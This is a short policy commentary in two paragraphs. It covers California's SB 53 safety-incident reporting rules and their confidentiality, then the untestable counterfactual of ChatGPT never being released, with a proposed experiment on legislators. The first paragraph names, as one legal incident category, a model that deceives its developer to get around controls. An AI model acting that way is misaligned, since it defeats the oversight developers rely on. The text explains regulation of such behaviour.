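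SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But three of the four categories of incident require death, injury or an actual catastrophe, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face could count only under the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The law also keeps the reports confidential and gives the public only anonymized summaries. Officials may therefore get an early warning that voters don't, and a legislature that responds mainly to voters may not act.

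Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had kept ChatGPT private and published good demonstrations instead. Europe might have written weaker rules, or it might have had three more years before the AI race intensified. Comparing countries doesn't help much, because news about ChatGPT reached all of them within days. Researchers could test a smaller part of the question by showing an unreleased model to randomly chosen legislators, giving others a written report on it, and comparing what the two groups do over the next year.
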